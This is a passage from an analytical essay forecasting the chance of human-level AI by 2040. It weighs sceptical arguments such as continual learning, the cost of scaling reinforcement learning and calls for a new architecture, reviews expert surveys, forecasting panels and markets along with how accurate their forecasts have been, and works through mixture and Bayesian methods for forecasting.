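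The most practical reply is that inefficiency matters only where data is scarce. A developer can train a model once, on a thousand lifetimes of practice, and then run millions of copies with the skill. This works for programming, because new exercises are easy to produce, but it works badly for a skill that exists in only one workplace or for decisions that a person makes a few dozen times in a career.

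ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar environments that people can work out by exploring. Scores rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that models are getting better at this, though training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the speed at which people master a new video game is still one of the main differences between them and current AI. Kokotajlo, whose timelines are much shorter than Sutskever's, agrees that models use data inefficiently but expects the problem to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research.

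Someone who accepts Sutskever's whole argument could still give a fairly high probability to human-level AI by 2040, because Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. But the argument implies that the missing ability will come from new research and not from more scale.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Patel made a similar argument about what happens after training. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, notice their own failures and gradually improve, while a language model starts every session at the same level. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. This missing ability is called continual learning, and Patel gave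 even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Patel's December 2025 essay added an argument based on how AI companies behave. They were paying experts to write exercises that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that either models would soon learn such skills by themselves, making the spending a waste, or human-level AI was not imminent. One of his examples is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job requires hundreds of such small skills, so building a training program for each would cost more than it saved.

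Some of this preparation would make sense even if models could learn on the job. Teaching a skill once and copying it takes less work than having every copy learn it again, and Patel accepts this for common tools. But much of what an employee knows is specific to one company or one week. Developers can partly compensate by letting a model keep notes and read a company's documents before it starts work. Notes help with facts and procedures, but less with skills that people acquire through practice, like the saxophone student's.

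Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Events in 2026 seem broadly consistent with the slower part of that forecast. In November, Patel still considered AI worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not work as a video editor on the podcast. The market for ready-made exercises has also grown, and *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) estimates it at $10 billion. To cover one small branch of finance, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, a supplier hires a specialist to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents now help produce these exercises, which may make it affordable to cover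 far more of the economy than Patel assumed.

The missing ability also shows up in robotics. With little training, people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. Patel infers that the hardware is mostly good enough and that robots lack the ability to learn as people do. Companies therefore have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. Google DeepMind's trial with car parts is only weak evidence against this view, because the robot did one task in a prepared setting. In the November debate, Erdil predicted that by the following year robots would be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If they can do so in unfamiliar homes, Patel's inference will look much weaker.

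By then Patel had changed his mind about what the missing ability implies. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he had put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent, down from 70. In December he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a system that has it. Eleven months later he expected such researchers to produce AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Models still did not learn on the job, but they had gone far in mathematics through persistence and wide knowledge. Patel now thinks AI research rewards the same qualities. As an example he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

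Cindy Wu objected, in a comment that Patel discusses, that the hard part of building human-level AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen and how fast it masters a new game. He also argued that better learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. The Skeptic of 2023 had already questioned text prediction as a measure, because models predicted text better than people but couldn't do people's jobs. Learning speed is a better measure. If AI researchers can reliably improve it in games, the remaining doubt is whether the improvement carries over to a workplace, where there is no score.

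### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

The success of reinforcement learning raised the question of how long it can continue. Pretraining has a well-measured scaling law, but Patel complained in December 2025 that no public equivalent existed for reinforcement learning and that optimists were borrowing the reputation of the older trend. He cited an estimate by Ord, who had combined OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models. A step comparable to that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times more pretraining. Letting a model reason about 1,000 times longer brings a similar gain. The charts suggested that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as longer reasoning does, and so

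required increase in reinforcement learning = 1,000² = 1,000,000

There is a plausible reason for such poor returns. In pretraining, a model receives a correction after every token. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in that result is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

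which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0.08 bits when p is 1 in 100. A model that attempts a week-long project and usually fails therefore learns very little from a great deal of computation. Developers can improve on this by choosing tasks of middling difficulty or by grading individual steps, but someone has to know how to grade them.

Returns from scaling reinforcement learning looked better at first because it started from so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 0.1 percent of a model's training compute, a hundredfold increase adds only about 10 percent to the total. Once it uses half, another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute, so scaling it further raises the total almost proportionally. At fivefold growth a year, a further millionfold increase would take 8.6 years, until about mid-2035, and would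 yield one improvement the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Ord's estimate implies that progress should have slowed by now unless other improvements made up the difference. But METR's time horizons and the Epoch index rose quickly through 2026, after reinforcement learning had stopped being a small part of the cost. The estimate relies on charts from one company's first attempts and leaves out better exercises and algorithms, which have presumably improved since. Nobody outside the companies can separate these contributions, though, and much of the measured progress is in mathematics and programming, where rewards are easiest to produce. The estimate now looks too pessimistic for easily checked work, but projects that take months to judge still provide too little information per attempt.

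### Calls for a different architecture

Others think that language models are the wrong kind of system, a doubt that most AI researchers in a 2025 survey shared. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has given a simple mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each step and mistakes are independent, the chance that a text of n steps contains none is

P(no mistake) = (1 − e)^n

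which approaches zero as the text gets longer. LeCun proposes systems that learn mainly from video and other sensory data, predict how a situation will develop in abstract terms, and plan by comparing the predicted results of their actions.

The formula assumes that nobody notices an error once it has occurred, so it fails as a general argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample. To write 17 million correct lines half of the time without ever going back, a model could make no more than one mistake in about 25 million lines, and no current model is that reliable. But a program detected the mistakes and Claude could correct them, so they did not accumulate. The assumption is still fair for some work, such as a business plan whose flaw becomes visible only after two years.

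LeCun's broader claim, that a system trained on text lacks a usable model of the physical world, is harder to test. Developers now train the leading models on images and video too, and language models help control robots. If these systems learn to handle the physical world, LeCun and his critics may well disagree about whether they still count as language models.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a high score on familiar problems is no sign of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it by giving the system enough practice material. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and apply memorised patterns, and that handling truly new problems would require combining them with a search for new programs. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, Chollet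 accepted that it could adapt to unfamiliar tasks and described it as a real departure from earlier models.

That reaction shows that the forecast is ambiguous about what counts as the current approach. Today's leading systems still use transformers, but they also reason at length, try several approaches and learn from checked results, much as Chollet recommended. Under the narrower reading of the three-driver assumption, which includes the near descendants of language models, these changes are progress within the current approach. Someone who thinks language models only predict text could say that the limit was real and that developers have already found a way around it. People who hold either view would expect the same results from the next generation of models, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

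A true ceiling would also matter less if AI could help find the next architecture. Systems that stall just below human level might still do most of the testing of alternatives, as Patel and Kokotajlo expect. That would raise P(by 2040 | do not suffice).

### Agency and common sense

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously worked at Epoch AI, has made perhaps the most careful case for slow progress. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 40 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. About a year and a half later, Erdil and Barnett discussed the reasons on an Epoch AI podcast.

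Erdil starts from Moravec's paradox, that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of computing and software progress to go from decent club player to world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use. Erdil concludes that evolution never optimised people for chess, which leaves room for enormous differences between them and makes the human level easy for a machine to pass. By contrast, almost everyone can use a fork, recover from a small setback or notice that a plan has stopped working. When people differ so little in a skill, evolution has probably optimised it heavily, and machines will take longer to match it.

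Models were improving at these ordinary skills much more slowly than at mathematics. Claude had read many guides to the video game Pokémon Red and could explain exactly how to get through it, but it needed about 72 hours to find its way out of an early cave. Erdil thinks most jobs depend on such skills. Mathematics is one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to technological progress, so automating it would leave all the others as bottlenecks.

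As Erdil says, the evolutionary argument describes a tendency and has exceptions. Language is an awkward one, because nearly everyone can hold a conversation, yet computers learned to do so before they could do research. Driving is another everyday skill, and AI now does it well in many cities. The comparison of rates is more direct evidence, and it has changed since 2025. To complete a week-long programming task, an AI has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes many times, though the task usually comes with clear instructions. Erdil now expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games.

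Erdil has revised these forecasts as evidence has come in. On the podcast, Erdil's median for remote jobs was about 30 years away, and Erdil gave Patel a similar figure for AI that could do everything a remote worker can. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 as of November 2026.

| When | Milestone | Erdil's median |
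|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 99 percent of fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| Spring 2025 | Any job that could be done remotely | About 2055 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague on the podcast, asked whether someone who keeps shortening a forecast should immediately shorten it further. Erdil answered that there had been too few revisions to reveal a bias. Another large revision in the same direction has since followed, which strengthens Barnett's point. Erdil preferred to look at revenue, which he considered more objective than math test scores. He had expected the leading companies to need about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, but by 2025 he considered OpenAI's target of $100 billion by 2029 plausible.

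Erdil still gives only about a 20 percent chance that AI better than any human expert will arrive before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. In the debate, they traced the difference to whether better AI could speed up progress enough if a company had a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. AI would have to use these so much more efficiently that progress fed on itself through many orders of magnitude and packed ten years of advances into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence supports high confidence that this could happen.

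However, someone can reject an explosion without expecting a plateau. Full automation is a stricter standard than Patel's "most cognitive labor", so a median of 2040 for full automation implies a probability above 50 percent that AI will meet Patel's standard by then. The best-known argument for slow progress is now compatible with Patel's original 70 percent.

### Where the arguments stand in December 2026

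| Argument | Kind of plateau | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning cannot add new abilities | Ceiling | Refuted |
| Language models cannot make discoveries | Ceiling | Refuted in mathematics |
| Mistakes accumulate until long reasoning fails | Ceiling | Refuted where something detects mistakes |
| Models memorise and do not generalise | Ceiling | Weakened: they generalise, but less well than tests suggest |
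| Reinforcement learning costs too much to scale | Input slowdown | Weakened: no slowdown so far |
| Human-level AI needs another architecture | Ceiling | Weakened, and partly a dispute about names |
| Agency and common sense arrive too slowly | Checkable work | Weakened: faster progress, and Erdil's median is now 2040 |
| Models need far more data than people | Checkable work | Still standing |
| Models do not learn on the job | Checkable work | Still standing |
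| Nobody can score good questions or long-term judgment | Checkable work | Still standing |

The remaining arguments all concern work with few examples or late feedback. If AI progress is confined to checkable work, companies should have to keep buying separate training exercises for each new job, and agents should continue to complete far shorter tasks in real offices than in tests. Agents that improve over several months at one company, without new training by the developer, would be the clearest evidence against such a limit. Forecasters would learn more about the remaining arguments from that improvement than from AI proving another famous theorem.

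## What experts, forecasters and markets predict, and how accurate they have been

Experts can draw on everything they know, including things they have seen at work, even if they could not put them into an equation. But published forecasts for 2040 range from under 4 percent to well over 50 percent. Some of this range reflects real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A good deal of the range also comes from differences in what the organisers asked, how they asked it and who replied.

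### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on risk would have no special reason to accept. The group paid respondents, and about 15 percent of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, asked each respondent for three year-and-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

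The survey's forecast for HLMI was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A smooth curve through those two points gives roughly 36 to 39 percent by 2040. The curve for full automation of labour reaches 10 percent only in 2037 and about 12 percent by 2040.

The two question formats lead to very different figures for 2040. Respondents asked to name years put even odds 17 years away, in 2040 itself, while those asked about fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put them 34 years away. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the fixed-date answers imply

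1 − 0.5^(17/34) = 29 percent by 2040

compared with 50 percent from the other group. Grace and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that people without a firm view spread their answers over whatever range the question offers, and a question that mentions 50 years offers a long one.

The result also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. If three researchers give 5, 20 and 80 percent, the mean is 35 percent and the median is 20 percent. The published curve is a mean, so a minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise it considerably. AI Impacts notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment.

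Of the researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 85 percent did not reply. A reader objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end, and that only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These checks are mainly relevant to the survey's answers about human extinction, and enthusiasm for AI could still bias the dates. If non-respondents would have averaged 25 percent for HLMI by 2040 instead of about 37, the figure for all researchers would be 27 percent. The one relevant bias that AI Impacts measured would make the survey's dates too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and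 were less likely to reply.

Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. From 2016 to 2022, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Question format cannot explain this shift, because even the 2023 respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates expected a shorter wait than the combined group had in 2022.

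AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, when some were already badly out of date. Todd reports that the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel called LEAP in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include AI scientists, policy researchers and economists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents took, and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers. The panel also includes superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment selects for their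 accuracy on geopolitical questions. Superforecasters' accuracy tends to persist from year to year, but nobody has shown that it extends to questions about technology decades ahead.

The panel's spring 2026 forecast implies about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and can be extended to later years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives dates that assume AGI arrives before 2100, so the table multiplies each probability by the 80 percent chance that it does.

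| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2040 (interpolated) | 27% | 22% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's headline date for AGI is 2050, but these figures put the overall chance below 50 percent until the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

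The product of two medians can be several points above or below the true median, as an invented example shows. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60, 80 and 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25, 10 and 60 percent chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80 and 25 percent, which multiply to 20 percent. But the experts' overall forecasts for 2039 are 15, 8 and 57 percent, with a median of 15. If the first and third experts swapped their answers about 2039, the two medians would stay the same, but the overall forecasts would become 36, 8 and 24 percent, with a median of 24.

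The panel's strict definition of AGI lowers its figure for 2040. A single office profession that AI can't do is enough to delay AGI, and most of the panel has to agree that a system qualifies, which could take a while. AI would reach Patel's "most cognitive labor" sooner, but nobody asked the panel how much sooner. If it were five years sooner, the panel's 2045 figure of 31 percent would apply to Patel's standard in 2040. If it were ten years, the 2050 figure of 40 percent would apply. The definition explains part of the difference from Patel's 70 percent, but it would have to add several decades to explain all of it.

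The experts also forecast AI's impact using the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. This is higher than the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, possibly because the 35 percent is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20 percent comes from medians. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's standard in every occupation.

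The institute had asked the same people about impact nine months earlier. Since then, the experts' average forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 on the scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Both changes are modest, and 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't give the answers. They could be more useful than another predicted date, because they would show whether experts doubt that the three drivers are enough without a new research idea, or doubt only the timing because of constraints such as electricity or regulation.

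Another question asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* after criticism. The two can differ. If everyone were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", for example, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half will agree, though it still depends on the panel's future opinion.

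### Tournaments, forecasting sites and markets

The lowest number comes from participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. They worked in teams and wrote up the arguments from their discussions. The organisers treated AI as transformative if world GDP rose at least 15 percent above its previous annual record, several times the usual growth rate.

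In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070, which implies at most 3.75 percent by 2040. Even allowing for the survey's demanding growth standard, this contrasts sharply with 2026, when LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than its experts do. However, the two groups of superforecasters may be different people, and they answered different questions.

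Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. Grace and colleagues cite its median date for AGI as 2039 in its 2023 forecasts and 2031 in its 2025 forecasts, so the expected wait fell from 16 years to 6 in two years. A median of 2031 implies a chance of more than 50 percent by 2040. People who volunteer to forecast AI may well be unusually excited about it. Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, gave a median of 2043 in 2023.

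Metaculus is not a market, since nobody has to risk money. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that prediction markets, like compute models, put central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Prices work less well for distant dates because a bet ties up money. If a trader can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a ticket that pays a dollar at the end of 2040 with a probability of 70 percent is worth only

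0.70 / 1.04^14 = 0.40 dollars today

Someone who read that price as a probability would get an estimate 30 points too low. Traders might also doubt that money would be worth as much to them after AGI, or that anyone would settle the bet properly.

The table lists these forecasts by date. The figures for 2040 from AI Impacts and LEAP involve interpolation.

| Forecast | Date asked | Milestone | Probability by 2040 |
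|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | World GDP 15% above its record | At most 3.75% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every occupation automatable | About 12% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | HLMI | 36–39% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI under the site's criteria | Over 50% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | About 22% |

Each source's forecasts are more optimistic than its earlier ones, but the table does not show a steady increase because the milestones differ so much. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models strengthens the evidence. It does, but by less than if the sources were independent, because forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work. For example, RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AI that matches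 people at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition is close to Patel's, but the estimate draws partly on expert surveys, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76 percent of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This result raises serious doubt about the three-driver assumption, but it is not a forecast of a 24 percent chance of AGI by 2040.

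The question had no deadline, and it concerned only one way of reaching AGI. A researcher who expects a new learning method to produce AGI in 2032 would agree with the 76 percent, and so would someone who thinks AGI is centuries away. "Current approaches" is also vague. Patel's three drivers include better algorithms, but respondents may have imagined only larger versions of the models that existed then.

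The 76 percent is a share of people, not a probability. "Unlikely" leaves plenty of room as well. On one of its own questions, AI Impacts defined the word as a chance of 10 to 40 percent. Consider a respondent who gives the current approach a 30 percent chance of being enough, an 80 percent chance of producing AGI by 2040 if it is, and a 50 percent chance that another approach will do so if it isn't. The total is

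0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 59 percent

This person would have joined the sceptical majority while expecting AGI by 2040. The survey can inform a forecaster's estimate of P(drivers suffice), but not the other terms in the identity. The survey also predates the mathematical discoveries of 2026, which disproved some of the usual reasons for doubt.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

AGI has not arrived yet, so nobody can check how well calibrated the people behind these numbers are about when it will. Forecasts of near-term measures, such as test scores and revenue, can be checked. In October 2026, Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months, many of them from LEAP. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it.

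| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
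| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solution of a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize | Median researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has some interest in showing that others were too cautious, but the outcomes are public.

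The time-horizon forecast shows how the error arose. The panel knew that the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. The experts had in effect continued METR's original trend, although horizons had been growing much faster since 2024. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025 by assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

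The experts give a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters give the same chance by 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching eight hours takes 1.4 more doublings. That would happen in late 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubles every seven. Naam's estimate from index scores implies that models have already passed eight hours.

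Todd also blames a mistaken intuition about percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test looks tiny, but under the logistic formula behind the Epoch index it takes nearly as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, and more than three times as much as a rise from 10 to 12. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will therefore underestimate progress on a test that models have just begun to solve.

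Mathematics was the largest surprise. The researchers' median date of 2054 still left some chance of an earlier solution, about 4 percent by September 2026 if they expected the same chance each year from December 2024. The LEAP experts, asked in 2025, put 60 percent on AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which on the same assumption gives about 6 percent within a year. Todd had given 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

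### Forecasts that were too fast

Well-known people in AI have often predicted progress too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had counted one success among five settled forecasts by September 2026. The successful forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

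Five forecasts are too few to calculate an error rate, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims, which are likely to be bolder than average. Altman's forecast is also hard to grade because it depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise within six months will take six to eighteen months. By that rule, AGI predicted in three years might take three to nine, although Todd tested the rule only on short promises.

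Researchers have also predicted progress too early. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and 2023. The 2023 respondents predicted later dates for 15 of them and earlier dates for three, despite seven years of progress and the arrival of ChatGPT. They also expected machines to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later than the 2016 respondents had. Some of this may be random variation between the surveys, but it is a reason not to assume that experts always underestimate AI.

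Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecast, but even $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world GDP. Because adoption takes time, the small effects so far are weaker evidence about human-level AI than about transformative AI. Still, if AI could already do most cognitive work cheaply, we would expect a clearer effect on employment.

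### How far to move a forecast for 2040

Forecasters who predicted progress too slowly over the past 18 months have a reason to bring their date for human-level AI forward. A rough way to calculate the change is to assume that everything on the path to AGI happens r times as fast as they expected. The end of 2040 was 14.7 years away when the LEAP panel answered in spring 2026. If events move r times as fast, the new probability for 2040 is whatever the panel gave for a date 14.7 × r years away:

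| Actual pace relative to the panel's expectation | Corresponding date on the panel's curve | Probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected) | End of 2040 | 22% |
| 1.2 | Late 2043 | 27% |
| 1.4 | Late 2046 | 32% |
| 2 | Mid-2055 | 46% |

Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 to 4.5 months, rather than every seven months as the panel expected, so r is between about 1.6 and 2. Applying that factor in full would roughly double the forecast for 2040. Progress on FrontierMath would suggest an even larger factor, because models made gains in about a year that Todd had expected to take more than four.

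A smaller change seems more reasonable. The errors in mathematics, programming and time horizons are closer to one surprise than to three, because all three measure work that a computer can check. The panel's definition of AGI also requires AI to master work in every office profession, where the remaining arguments for a plateau apply and the measured effects have been small. Growth in computing power will probably slow after 2028, so a pace that holds for 18 months may not hold for 14 years.

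If about half of the surprise persists, r is around 1.4 and the panel's forecast rises by ten points, to 32 percent. The half is a judgment, and a forecaster who thinks progress in mathematics will soon carry over to other work would use an r closer to 2, or near 1 if they think it won't. The forecast rises to 41 percent if we also use Patel's looser standard and assume that AI reaches it five years earlier on the panel's schedule.

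The correction depends on the forecaster's own record. Someone who predicted the recent test scores accurately has nothing to correct. Events have moved somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, so anyone who treated that scenario as a schedule should push its dates back. Patel's 2023 essay contains no short-range forecasts of this kind.

Faster progress on familiar tests cannot by itself raise the panel's figure above 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent covers futures in which most panellists never agree this century that AGI exists. An expert would need evidence about the missing abilities to reduce that share.

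## How to weigh a sizeable chance of a plateau

Forecasters who take the sceptics seriously can make a mixture forecast instead of deciding who is right. They make one forecast for a world in which current methods lead to human-level AI and another for a world in which progress stalls, then average the two, weighting each by the probability of that world.

### Combining two scenarios

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. A forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that the three drivers are enough and, if they are, a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2040. The remaining 30 percent goes to a plateau, after which human-level AI has to wait for a new approach. If a new approach has a 2 percent chance of producing it each year, the chance over the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040 is

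1 − 0.98^14 = 0.246

or about 25 percent. The overall chance of human-level AI by 2040 is then

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.246 = 0.704

The total matches Patel's 70 percent from 2023, but Patel's figure covered only success through the three drivers, which contributes 63 points here. The other 7 points come from a new approach that succeeds after a plateau. The 30 percent chance of missing the date consists of 7 points for drivers that work too slowly and 23 for a plateau that lasts beyond 2040.

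The 90 percent is close to the results of the compute calculation. Assuming some feasible amount of compute is enough, it gave 83 percent with a slowdown after 2028, and 91 percent if AI also sped up progress by a factor of 1.2. The 2 percent has weaker support. Davidson's base rate implied only about 0.3 percent a year, but a higher figure seems reasonable because AI research now has far more money and people, and AI that had stalled below human level could still test new ideas. Someone who shares Sutskever's optimism about finding a better way to learn might use 5 percent. The table gives the chance of human-level AI by 2040 for different inputs.

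| Yearly chance of a new approach | 10% weight on a plateau | 30% weight | 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 81% | 64% | 47% |
| 2% | 83% | 70% | 57% |
| 5% | 86% | 78% | 71% |

In the middle row, someone who gives a plateau a 10 percent chance and someone who gives it 50 percent differ by 26 percentage points on the probability of human-level AI by 2040. In the bottom row they differ by only 15, because a plateau matters less if researchers are likely to find a way past it.

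Averaging dates works less well than averaging probabilities. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI around 2030 if current methods work and around 2070 if they don't, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. The average date is 2050, but arrival in that year is unlikely under either scenario.

Forecasters can also mix methods. For their August 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues weighted three ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder has to be. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, partly because they found an Automated Coder's uplift easier to estimate than its time horizon or revenue. But a mixture of methods allows for a plateau only if at least one of the methods does.

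### Updating on recent progress

The weight on a plateau should change as evidence comes in. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose the progress of the past three years had a probability of 0.8 if there is no ceiling and 0.2 if there is one nearby. The probability of a plateau falls from 30 percent to

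(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 = 10 percent

and the forecast for 2040 rises from 70 to 84 percent.

The forecaster has to choose the 0.8 and 0.2 as if it were still 2023, which is hard to do honestly once the results are known. The forecaster can also easily count the same surprise more than once. Applying this update separately to mathematics, programming and time horizons would reduce the probability of a plateau to less than 1 percent, even though the three are closer to one surprise than to three.

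A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every plateau as a ceiling on all tasks. AI could also go far beyond people in checkable work while stalling everywhere else, and a sceptic who expected this would have predicted the same recent progress as an optimist. If half of the original 30 percent belonged to this possibility, the update looks different:

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of recent progress | After |
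|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | 70% | 0.8 | 79% |
| A nearby ceiling on all tasks | 15% | 0.2 | 4% |
| A ceiling only on tasks that nobody can check | 15% | 0.8 | 17% |

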